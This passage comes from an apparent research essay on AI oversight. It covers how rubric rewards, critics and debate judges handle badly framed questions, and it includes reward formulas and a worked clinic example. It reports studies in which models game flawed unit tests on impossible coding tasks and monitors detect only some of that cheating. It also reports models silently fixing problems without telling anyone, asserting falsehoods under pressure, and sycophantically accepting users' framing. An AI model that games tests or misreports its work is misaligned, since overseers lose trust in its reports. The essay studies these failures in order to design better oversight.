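Eight models answered 3,027 advice questions that also had human replies. GPT-4o classified each reply, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time. On average, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies and people in 60%, so people challenged the framing about four times as often.

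Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human replies as correct, and some of the people may have been wrong to object. The study shows that models challenge framings less often than people do, but it does not establish how much more often they should. The researchers also examined datasets of human preferences, which developers use to train models, and found that these implicitly reward socially sycophantic behaviour, which may explain why models object less often.

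Whether a model accepts the user's framing may also depend on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a later version of ELEPHANT, which still measures acceptance of the user's framing. According to the paper, developers commonly tune consumer chat apps to be warm and supportive. Researchers usually run critics through an API, so results from an app may not apply to critics.

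### The same models as critics

All of these studies tested models on answering questions, not on reviewing answers, and newer models may do better. If a model accepts a premise when it answers a question, there is some reason to expect that a copy reviewing the answer will accept it too. The copy has the same knowledge and reads the same question, along with an answer that treats the premise as true.

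Cancer-Myth offers some evidence for this worry. Zhu and colleagues tested MDAgents, a system in which several models play doctors and discuss a case before replying. It had performed very well on seven medical benchmarks, but it corrected only 2.2% of the false presuppositions, fewer than GPT-4o did alone. The researchers suspect that its discussions suit problems with explicit clinical facts better than questions with hidden mistakes. This evidence is only suggestive because MDAgents is not a critique protocol, but it shows that adding models to a discussion doesn't guarantee that one of them will question the premise.

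There is also reason for optimism, because a critic's job is to find faults, so its situation may be closer to that of the models that Li and colleagues told to check for errors. But those models were told to check the premises, while critics are usually told to check the answer. None of these studies measured what a critic with the usual instructions would do.

A rough calculation suggests that the instructions matter more than the number of models. GPT-4o pointed out 11% of the faults unprompted. Adding a second copy as a critic that also finds 11% would raise the combined rate to 1 − 0.89² ≈ 21% if the two find faults independently, but leave it at 11% if they find exactly the same ones. With a critic that is instructed to check the premises and finds 57.4%, the combined rate would be about 62% if the two are independent, and 57.4% if the critic finds everything the answerer does. The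 calculation assumes that a model finds faults as well when criticizing as when answering, which may not be true.

Telling the critic to check the premises would therefore be an easy way to catch more of the faults that are visible in the question. It should help less with false beliefs that the critic shares. It may not help much at the clinic, where the critic would see a sensible question and a good reminder text but no bus timetable. The critic could honestly write only that somebody should find out why patients miss their appointments. This advice would be valuable, but it would fail under Marro and colleagues' rules because it comes without a witness.

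## Rubric grading: how an answer that rejects the task is scored

A critic can at least write an objection to the question for a reviewer to read. In rubric grading, training uses only the score, so an objection has no effect on training unless it changes that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula for the number, which is the reward *R* of a response:

*R* = [ Σ₊ *w* · *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) ] / Σ |*w*|

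Each criterion has a weight *w*. The verifier's verdict *g* is 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, which describe what a response should do. Σ₋ runs over those with negative weights, which describe faults. A response earns the points for a fault by avoiding it. The denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so *R* lies between 0 and 1.

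When a rubric criterion describes a fault, "met" is a bad result for the answer. The verifier's instructions include the example criterion "Is overly verbose", which a concise answer does not meet. Every weight in the researchers' own training data was positive, but other rubrics include penalties.

### Scoring three replies to the clinic

Suppose the clinic manager's request for a reminder text comes with the five criteria below. The first reply is a plain reminder with a few words on why it should work. The second drafts no text and instead explains at some length that most of these patients have no bus. The third drafts the same reminder as the first and adds a warning about the buses, which takes the whole response past 160 characters.

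| Criterion | Weight | Plain reminder | Bus explanation only | Reminder plus warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reminder message | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Response is within 160 characters | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Message is clear to patients | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains what effect to expect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Omits the appointment time | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reward** | | **12/12** | **1/12** | **10/12** |

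The bus explanation scores 1/12, for saying that no text will have much effect. An empty reply would score higher, at 2/12, for being short enough.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Each criterion is reasonable for a text message, and every verdict in the table is correct. The length criterion is a little careless, since the limit should apply to the message and not to the whole response. With that fixed, the reminder plus warning would also score 12/12, so the warning would neither lower nor raise the score.

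Other scoring rules can be harsher. HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides the total by the positive points available. Under that rule, the plain reminder would score 10/10, the reminder plus warning 8/10, and the bus explanation −1/10.

A total also hides the reason for a low score. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. A reminder that leaves out the appointment time would score 10/12 here, the same as a complete reminder with a warning about the buses. The verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues used writes a short explanation of each verdict, which could mention the buses, but only the verdicts enter the formula.

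Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates a response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. This may well be a better use of the verdicts, but the method is meant for criteria where meeting each one is a sign of a better response. The criterion "Drafts a reminder message" doesn't fit that description if the best reply contains no message.

### One low score among eight

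Most of the rubric experiments described here use the reward to train the model through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight responses for the clinic. Seven are plain reminders that score 1, and one is a reminder with a warning that scores 10/12, or about 0.833. The average is (7 + 0.833) / 8 ≈ 0.979, so the response with the warning scores about 0.146 below average and each plain reminder scores about 0.021 above it.

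The usual next step is to divide these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 0.059 here. The results, called advantages, are −2.47 for the response with the warning and +0.35 for each plain reminder.

Because of the division, a response that scores lower than seven equal ones gets an advantage of −2.47 whether it lost two points or eleven. So if the bus explanation had been the only low-scoring response, training would have discouraged it as strongly as it discourages the reminder with a warning attached. Scores in real groups vary for many other reasons, which would weaken the effect, but one loosely worded criterion could still be enough to teach a model to leave such warnings out.

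Correcting the length criterion would give all eight responses the same score, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. It also learns nothing about warnings from a group in which no response contains one, however the rubric scores them.

### Verifier errors and missing criteria

A rubric score can mislead because the verifier misapplies a criterion or because the rubric lacks one it needs. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these causes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then regraded the responses.

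The researchers measured verifier errors as the share of newly credited criteria for which all three regraders rejected the credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the response never made.

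A better verifier wouldn't help the clinic, because the verdicts there were already right. The study's other comparison is closer to the clinic's problem. The three capable models compared responses from before and after training with the strong verifier, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

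On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubric weights may explain these changes. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model could therefore gain a lot by adding material and lose little by getting some of it wrong. The researchers call this link a correlation, since they did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

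So a model can improve on the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the list leaves out. A rubric can also leave out whether the question was the right one, and it seems reasonable to expect a similar result there. But the evidence for this is indirect, because accuracy and brevity are qualities of an answer to the question as asked, and the study was not designed to include badly framed questions. The judges who worked without a rubric also took the question as given. They scored, among other things, whether a response "stays focused on the question asked", so a paragraph about buses might have lost points with them as well.

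Mahmoud and colleagues remark that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. This is even more true of framing errors, because a person who could list the errors in their own question would usually ask a better one.

### Repairs that keep the requirements

Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Such a change matters for framing only if it lets someone reconsider the task, not just the criteria for judging answers to it.

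The simplest repair is to leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this, omitting the same part for every response in a group so that the scores stay comparable. Because no criterion counts every time, a trick that satisfies one of them earns reward less reliably.

In tests of the method, a weaker judge supplied the reward, and a stronger judge scored the answers without affecting training. When no criteria were dropped, the weaker judge's score on a hard subset of HealthBench kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On a set of science questions, it raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

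The largest gain on the medical questions looks promising for framing. It was on criteria for context awareness, where the pass rate at the end of the comparison went from 31.3% to 44.0%. But this was a single run of the 8-billion-parameter model. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the same setting moved the rate only from 34.0% to 34.5%, and a lower dropout rate reduced it to 26.7%.

Dropout can only remove criteria. Suppose training at the clinic drops two of the five criteria at random at each step. On average, the length criterion stays in for three steps out of five, and in those steps the reminder with a warning still gets −2.47 in a group with seven plain ones. In the other two steps it gets zero. The average penalty for the warning shrinks to −1.48, but no step rewards it. Yang and colleagues prove a similar general result, that before the scores are standardized, dropout shrinks a response's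 average advantage without changing its direction.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) goes further and revises the criteria during training. After each stage, a model reads one of the trained model's responses and may propose new wording for one criterion. The revision takes effect only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on 20 other cases and a separate review approves it. On a set of biomedical questions, one small model reached 78.4% accuracy with the full method, compared with 72.4% with an ordinary fixed rubric.

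The revisions "clarify wording but not requirements", and the reviewer is instructed to reject any wording that introduces a new target. At the clinic, the procedure might therefore improve the length criterion by correcting "response" to "message", but the reviewer should reject a new requirement to find out why patients stay away.

MetaRubric also increases the weight of groups of criteria that responses fail more often than average, by up to a fifth in the published settings. This could make matters worse. If many responses broke the length limit because they included a warning, the length limit could then count for more.

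The method does vary the task in one way, by pairing each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age. It may also add or remove criteria to fit the change. A pair could differ in whether patients can reach the clinic, but somebody would have to think to mention transport in the prompt, and both versions would still ask for a text.

### Where new requirements could come from

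Other methods do write new requirements, some by comparing two responses during training and turning the differences into criteria. If only one response mentions the buses, and whoever compares them considers that an advantage, "considers whether patients can get to the clinic" could become a criterion. If both responses assume that a text is the answer, they don't differ on that point, so comparing them won't produce a criterion that questions it.

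In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also compare responses, one from a stronger model and one from the model they are about to train, but they write all the criteria before training and do not change them afterwards. They also rewrite the training prompt, which they note rubric methods generally treat as fixed. Of these repairs, only this one changes the task itself, though it does so to make the task easier to grade. For example, a question about how much testosterone is safe for men became one about a consultant who finds a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter's annual health check.

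On a set of hard prompts, the model trained this way scored 76.5, compared with 68.6 for a model trained with rubrics on the original questions. But the rewriting instructions require the new question to cover a strict subset of the old one. A rewriter could narrow the manager's question to texts for patients over 70 with morning appointments, but could not widen it to include opening hours.

Early in the same project, a model that narrowed the questions without guidance often cited guidelines or documents that did not exist. The criteria for those questions then tested whether the response declined to answer. In the case the researchers examined most closely, all four sampled responses tried to help and failed every criterion, which left no score differences to train on.

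Zhang and colleagues sensibly excluded questions about documents that don't exist. But such a question has a false presupposition, and a good response would have pointed this out. The criteria correctly required something other than an ordinary answer, but a model that never tried such a response couldn't learn it from them.

People revise their criteria too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes an interface in which people grade a sample of a model's outputs so that software can pick automatic graders that agree with them. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

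Drift could be useful for correcting the framing. The clinic manager might write the five criteria in good faith, read a reply about the buses, and realize that "drafts a reminder message" should never have carried the most weight. If the rubric were fixed, that realization would not change the scores. But the manager has to see such a reply first, so reading a varied sample before training is more likely to help than reading one afterwards, when training may have made such replies rare.

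### Criteria that credit rejecting a premise

A more direct fix is to give points for challenging the question. Kumar and Chopra (2026) publish a grading prompt that does this in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, though they used it to test models, not to train them. The judge returns 1 if a response deals with a false presupposition, for instance by "correcting it, rejecting the premise, or reframing the question appropriately", and 0 if the response proceeds as if the presupposition were true. One of the test questions is why cold wind has a higher pitch than warm wind, when in fact faster wind has the higher pitch.

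As a rubric criterion, this would allow and reward a framing challenge. The judge doesn't have to notice the error, though, because its prompt states both the false presupposition and the correct information. Even with this help, two judge models gave the same verdict on only 82% to 87% of responses, depending on which model wrote them.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) show in *When and What to Ask* that rewards of this kind can greatly change a model's behaviour. They took questions with known answers and had a model insert confident but false claims, such as a wrong step in a calculation. The rubric for each question listed the claims the response had to correct.

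The model in training could talk to a simulated user for a few turns. Before the last turn, it received −2 for giving a final answer too early, −0.8 for a question that addressed none of the listed items, 0.8 for addressing some of them and 1 for addressing them all. On the last turn, it received 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for asking another question.

In cases where the model gave a final answer, it corrected all the false claims 18.8% of the time before training and 89.4% afterwards. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 44.3% to 54.8%. It also asked a needless question after settling everything on the list in 46.3% of conversations, up from 0.8%. The same judge model supplied the rewards and the test results, so some of the improvement may reflect what that judge happens to accept.

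Zhao and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and the model that wrote the false claims also listed them, so the rubric could name each one. The clinic lacks this advantage, because a manager who knew enough to write "points out that no bus runs during clinic hours" into a rubric would not need to ask for a text.

#### Criteria for asking

A criterion can also credit a response for seeking information, even when no one knows in advance what that information will be. Fan and Yoon describe a conversation in which a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives.

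At the clinic, a similar criterion might be "raises the question of why patients miss appointments", with weight *c*. The plain reminder would score 12/(12 + *c*) and the reminder plus warning would score (10 + *c*)/(12 + *c*), so the response with the warning would score higher if *c* is more than 2. With a weight of 3, the scores are 0.80 and 0.87. In the group of eight, the response with the warning would then have an advantage of +2.47 instead of −2.47. The bus explanation on its own would need a weight above 11 to beat the plain reminder, so the rubric would still favour doing the task and objecting to it in the same response.

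The verifier may give credit for such a criterion even when the response doesn't meet it. In the stent example, the model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions and never asked for the patient's location, but the verifier still gave it credit. Fan and Yoon tested how common this is by deleting the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. They propose scoring each criterion on whether the response meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, then counting only the lowest of the three scores.

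Adding a general criterion to every rubric, such as "points out any problem with the question", could easily lead a model to include a stock line about considering other causes, whether or not the question has a problem. Yang and colleagues found that criteria that repeat across prompts are the easiest to satisfy with a template. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, pass rates rose most during training for criteria that asked for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet many of these by adding the same sentence to every answer.

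A general criterion also leaves the judge with the hard part, deciding what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues compared general criteria with specific ones that spell out what to look for. Judge models agreed with a reference judge more closely on the specific criteria, averaging 0.72 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, although there were only 59 examples of general criteria.

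The criterion "Raises the question of why patients miss appointments" is a reasonable compromise. A verifier can check it by reading the response, and the person writing it needs only to suspect that the cause matters. But someone still has to suspect this for each new task, and someone has to answer when the model asks. Zhao and colleagues simulated a user who could reply, but in ordinary rubric training the response ends with the question and the verifier grades it at that point.

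## Ways to let a challenge to the question count

A rubric criterion about why patients stay away helps only with the task it belongs to. Overseers could instead change the review procedure to allow challenges to the question's framing on any task. The table lists four ways to do this, each based on an existing practice. The exact rules are proposals, and nobody seems to have compared all four.

| Design | Input | Decision rule | Output |
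|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the question | The question, the asker's purpose, the answers and any objection | The judge rules on the question first and compares the answers only if it passes | A winning answer, or "badly framed" with a reason |
| Option to stop | The task, its materials and a way to end the work | The system stops if it finds that it cannot honestly do the task as described, and a person decides what happens next | Finished work, or a report of the fault |
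| Review before answering | The question, the asker's purpose and what the asker is able to change, but no answers | The reviewer passes the question, asks for information or proposes a new wording, which the asker may refuse | A question that is ready to answer |
| Two-part answer | The question and the asker's purpose | The reviewer scores the requested work and the challenge separately | The work, plus a challenge if there is one |

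Three of the designs need a record of the asker's purpose. One sentence may be enough, such as "we want fewer missed appointments and can afford one change this year".

### A verdict on the question

The smallest change to debate is to let the judge declare the question badly framed instead of naming a winner. It makes sense for the judge to rule on the framing before comparing the answers, because one answer to a badly framed question can still be more persuasive than the other.

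The overseers have to define "badly framed". The logicians' definition of an unsound question would cover the withdrawn night train but not the clinic. A wider definition could use framing loss. Under it, the challenger names an action that the question leaves out, and the judge upholds the challenge if that action would beat the best answer on offer by more than a set margin.

Suppose the margin is 20 appointments a month. Moving the clinic's hours would save 90 appointments and the best text would save 10, so the challenge succeeds. If most patients had just forgotten their appointments, and the new hours would save only 12, the challenge would fail and the manager would get the best text. Without a margin, a challenger could challenge nearly any question successfully by finding an action slightly better than the permitted answers.

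The judge still has to estimate both numbers, and a challenger has an incentive to exaggerate the first, but the opponent can dispute that estimate in the debate. A false presupposition is simpler to challenge because the challenger only has to produce the railway's announcement and doesn't need to propose another way home.

A system must also gain something when it obtains a verdict that the question is faulty. The rule of Marro and colleagues drops a faulty question without rewarding the system that challenged it.

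### When a challenge pays

Suppose a system in training can either answer a question or challenge it. An ordinary answer has an expected reward of *a*. A challenge earns *g* if the judge upholds it and costs *c* if the judge rejects it. If the judge upholds it with probability *p*, challenging is the better choice when

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (*g* + *c*)

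With *g* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.6, the threshold is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. A challenge with a 70% chance of success would therefore earn less on average than an ordinary answer. Other values give quite different results:

| Upheld challenge, *g* | Rejected challenge, *c* | Ordinary answer, *a* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | More than 53% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | More than 73% |
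| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Never pays |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Never pays |

The formula also reproduces the earlier result for two equally skilled debaters. An ordinary answer beats another ordinary answer half the time, so *a* = 0.5. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 0, the threshold is then one half.

In the last row of the table, an upheld challenge earns nothing. The formula gives 1.1/0.5 = 2.2, which no probability can exceed. Also removing the penalty for a failed challenge would not fix this. Every challenge would then earn zero, so the system would benefit from challenging only when it expected to lose points by answering. Training would teach models to object to questions they couldn't answer, whether or not those questions were badly framed.

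The third row describes the clinic. A plain reminder earned full marks under its rubric, so *a* = 1, and no challenge can do better if rewards stop at 1. The overseers could raise the maximum. Alternatively, they could check the framing of every question, whether or not the system objects, and give ordinary answers nothing when a question fails. An ordinary answer would then earn *a* only with probability 1 − *p*, and the threshold would become

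*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (*g* + *a* + *c*)

This is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, for the original numbers and 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, for the clinic, so a challenge can be worth making even when the ordinary answer satisfies the rubric perfectly.

This second rule needs somebody other than the system to find the fault, and scalable oversight exists because reviewers often can't. But when training compares a group of responses, one response could reveal the fault in the others. Suppose one of eight responses mentions the buses and the judge upholds the challenge. If that response scores 1 and the seven plain reminders score 0, its advantage is +2.47 and theirs is −0.35, the exact reverse of the result under the original rubric.

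The probability *p* also depends on the judge. Suppose the judge never upholds a mistaken challenge but recognizes a sound one only 70% of the time. Then *p* cannot exceed 0.70, so with a threshold of 0.73 it would not be worthwhile to challenge even a question that is certainly faulty. If the judge recognizes 90% of sound challenges, the system would need to be about 81% sure that a question is faulty before challenging it. Overseers could also lower the threshold by reducing *c*, but this would lead to more mistaken challenges.

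### Stopping to report a faulty task

A verdict on the question comes after the answers are finished, but an AI agent working alone on a long task may find a fault in the question halfway through. It needs a way to report the fault then.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what models do when a programming task contradicts itself. It used two established sets of tasks, one of hard programming puzzles and one of repairs to real software. Each task has a written specification and unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a program's output. The researchers created the contradiction by having a model alter the tests but not the specification.

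The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong output, say 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the wrong test sits alongside the correct one, so the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. Each version had 103 puzzles and 349 repairs. For the repairs, they also checked that the original, correct solution now failed.

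The instructions gave the specification priority over the tests. A program could pass the tests only by violating the specification, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating, and the ideal score was 0%. In the terms used for the clinic, the task has a faulty measure of success, and a good programmer would report the fault.

GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs and o3, another OpenAI model, on 49%, even though the instructions told both models to stop if they found a flawed test. But the set-up gave them no real way to stop. After a failed submission, an agent received a list of the failed tests and was expected to continue, with up to ten submissions in all.

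Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, sound tasks fell relatively little. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it may not be enough for every model.

A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee useful reports. An agent counts as honest whether it explains the contradiction or uses up its ten submissions without passing. Researchers would also have to read the agents' reports to learn whether the exit helps people correct faulty tasks.

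Allowing several submissions instead of one seems to add to the problem. Across all the models, it raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on sound tasks from 80% to 83%, which is a reason to allow it.

#### Instructions to examine the tests

The same study compared four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to evaluate the tests critically and, if it found a flawed one, to stop and explain the flaw instead of writing code to pass it.

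GPT-5's cheating rate was as high as 92% with a looser prompt and fell to 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the unaltered puzzles. The drop in cheating fits Li and colleagues' finding that models report many more faulty premises when told to look for faults. But the strictest prompt also told the model to stop, so examining the tests may account for only part of the drop.

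On the multi-file repairs, instructions had much less effect. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Adding the exit then lowered GPT-5's rate by another 45 percentage points. Permission to stop apparently had more effect when the model had a way to act on it.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the models worse at sound tasks, and an agent that cannot see a test cannot report that the test is wrong. An honest report from the agent would also spare overseers from having to look for cheating afterwards, which is unreliable. When two Claude models read records of successful cheating on the repairs, they detected only 42% to 65% of it, depending on the model.

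#### Newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes results from the company's own set of impossible coding tasks. Mythos Preview cheated less often than any earlier Claude model, both by default and when told not to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial online summary, it cheated 37.5% of the time by default and 20.0% with the instruction, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

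Anthropic also tested tasks that involve operating a computer, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The request has a false presupposition, and the right response is to ask the user what to do. According to the summary, Mythos Preview failed 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with one that discouraged workarounds. Opus 4.6 failed more often with the discouraging prompt (31.6%) than with the neutral one (24.0%), so such an instruction may not help every model.

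Models asked to report problems may also leave many unreported. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organization METR, noted that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, according to its system card, cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when the prompt asked it to tell the user if the task was infeasible or a test was wrong.

Some failures are harder to notice. While reviewing Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic found cases in which the model decided that a problem contained a typo and solved a corrected version without saying so. The correction may well have been right, but whoever wrote the problem would not learn of the mistake. In separate coding tests, the model occasionally went along with a user's wrong diagnosis. For instance, it kept waiting for a file to synchronize after seeing that the settings pointed to the wrong filename.

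Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. That is encouraging, but a model can admit failure without identifying what was wrong with the task. The same model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knew to be false when its instructions asked it to and it judged the harm to be low.

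The stop option wouldn't suit the clinic. The system can write a reminder text, so nothing in the work would prompt it to stop. If it did stop, the manager would have neither a text nor a new timetable. The remaining two designs are better suited to questions that have good answers but leave out something more important.

### Reviewing the question first

If a reviewer considers the question before anyone answers it, no attractive answer can distract them, and changing the question won't waste time already spent on an answer. Baer and colleagues put two phases before any discussion of solutions for a similar reason.

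Such a review could catch an error that technical support workers have long called the XY problem. A user wants to achieve Y, decides that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X. The office worker who asked how to print a document and scan it back in actually wanted a PDF. The name goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond, whose guide to asking technical questions listed "How can I use X to do Y?" among the questions to avoid. Raymond advised asking about Y directly, because X may be the wrong method.

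Support workers usually solve this by asking why the user needs the information. An AI system could easily do the same, and in the office worker's case one question would probably be enough.

A statement of purpose would not be enough at the clinic. The manager has already explained that the text is meant to reduce missed appointments, but doesn't know why patients miss them. A reviewer would also have to ask about causes, and somebody would have to find the answer. So this kind of review should use evidence about the problem as well as a statement of purpose.

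#### Recording disputes about the question

If the reviewer and the asker disagree, they need a way to keep track of the argument. Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed one in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). In their issue-based information systems, an issue is a disputed question. People respond to it with positions and support or attack those positions with arguments.

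An argument can lead to a further issue, and people can also question the original issue. Kunz and Rittel recognized that a group may replace an issue instead of settling it. gIBIS, a 1980s computer program based on their method, had one kind of link for issues raised to question another issue and a separate kind for issues that replaced another.

The manager might enter "Which reminder text would work best?" as an issue, with three texts as positions. Someone who knew about the buses could add a linked issue, "Why do patients miss appointments?", and mark it as questioning the first. A critic who may only fault answers would have to disguise the same objection as an argument against one of the texts.

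The method has a place for the challenge but no rule for deciding it. For AI oversight, one could add a rule that nobody may choose a text while a challenge to the issue remains open. This could delay decisions indefinitely, so the rule would also need a deadline and someone with the authority to decide any challenge still open at that point.

#### When an early review is worth its cost

Reviewing every question takes time, and most questions may be fine. The average benefit of reviewing a question is roughly the share of questions that are badly framed, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the average framing loss that a correction would avoid. If one question in 20 is as badly framed as the clinic's, with a framing loss of 80 appointments, and the reviewer catches half of those questions, the average benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 80 = 2 appointments per question.

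Review is worthwhile in this example if it costs less than two kept appointments are worth. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrongly rejecting a good question, but it suggests a short check could be worthwhile even when framing errors are uncommon. It probably wouldn't be worthwhile for a question with little at stake.

An early review will also miss faults that appear only during the work. Kimball's engineer, for example, discovered the mistake about the particle sizes only after doing the calculation. A programmer may have to run two tests to discover that they conflict. An early review therefore works best with an option to stop later.

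### Doing the work and challenging the task

The fourth design requires less certainty. The system writes the reminder text and adds a note that many patients may have no bus. If the note is wrong, the manager still has a usable text.

The reviewer applies the rubric to the text alone, so the note can't break the length limit, and judges the note by whether it is correct and serves the manager's purpose. Let an upheld challenge add a bonus *b* to the ordinary reward, and let a rejected one subtract *c*. Adding a challenge pays when

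*a* + *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The ordinary reward *a* cancels out, so a system that writes excellent reminder texts has as much reason to mention the buses as one that writes poor ones. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a successful challenge brings the total reward to 1, the same as *g* in the first calculation. If *c* is still 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If *c* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.20.

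The calculation assumes that writing the note doesn't make the text worse and that the bonus *b* is greater than zero. If *b* is zero, adding a challenge never increases the reward, and if there is also no penalty, training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

This design doesn't suit every task. If the night train no longer runs, there is no correct platform to give the traveller. A program that satisfies two contradictory tests would be worse than no program. A busy manager might also copy the text and ignore the note, so the answer should probably put the challenge first when the framing loss is large.

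#### How Stack Exchange handles frame challenges

People on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, already use this design, along with a version in which the challenge stands alone. They call an answer that disputes a question's assumptions a "frame challenge". Such an answer may solve the asker's problem in a way the asker didn't request or even ruled out. If a player of a fantasy game asks which horse is fastest because they need to reach a distant town by sunset, an ordinary answer names a horse, even if it will arrive after midnight, while a frame challenge might suggest flying instead.

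People on the network commonly advise answering the question as asked in addition to challenging it, but there are exceptions. For example, if a player asks how to harass another player into leaving the group, the best answer only challenges the question.

The moderator Wrzlprmft wrote *How to deal with a question that contains a false premise?* to prevent unnecessary confrontation on the network's site about academic life. It defines a frame challenge as a claim that a question rests on a misconception, a wrong assessment of the situation or something similar. Users have a lot of leeway in following this guidance, but moderators step in when someone departs from it drastically.

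Users elsewhere on the network have argued that a frame challenge must include its reasons. One of their examples is a question about how many recycled milk cartons it would take to build an underwater habitat. "Use soda cans" is a poor reply because it doesn't explain why the asker should abandon the cartons. A better reply explains that cartons break down in water, then recommends recycled cans, which would last longer and still meet the asker's aim of using recycled material.

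Users of question-and-answer sites disagree about whether an answer that challenges the question must also offer an alternative solution. Some think an objection without one belongs in a comment, since its only use is to get the asker to revise the question. Others reply that a proof that something is impossible can be useful on its own and may be too long for a comment. The second view seems better for AI oversight. An AI system may have good evidence that a proposed fix, such as a reminder text, won't solve the problem without knowing what would, and requiring a solution would prevent it from reporting that evidence.

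Users vote frame challenges up or down like other answers, so they can reward a good one and penalize a bad one. Others can still answer the original question, and the asker, who often knows things the answerers don't, can compare the responses and decide whether the challenge applies. An oversight procedure could copy this by collecting several answers and keeping a sound challenge even when an ordinary answer scores higher. However, the sites' guidance records what experienced users consider good practice and does not measure how often frame challenges are right or askers accept them.

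Not every Stack Exchange site has welcomed frame-challenge answers. In *Does Parenting.SE entertain frame-challenge answers?*, a user of the parenting site pointed out that people had long treated it as doctrine that answers do not challenge a question's premise, although nobody had written this into the site's rules. In one example, a parent asks how to get a teenager to clean their room, and the frame challenge is that the teenager has other things to worry about and the parent should do the cleaning.

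That reply disputes the parent's aim, whereas the remark about the buses helps the clinic manager achieve theirs. A complete ban on challenging the question would prevent replies like the first, but it would also prevent someone from pointing out that a teenager with no shelves or cupboards has nowhere to put anything. A narrower rule could let answerers dispute the facts and the method while leaving the aim to the parent.

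## Experiments on making human reviewers examine assumptions

Most of these designs leave the final decision to a person, who may not want to reopen a question that seemed settled. Since the late 1960s, management researchers have tested ways to make planners examine their assumptions. Most of this work concerns two procedures, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, which closely resemble critique and debate.

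### Attacking a plan and building its opposite

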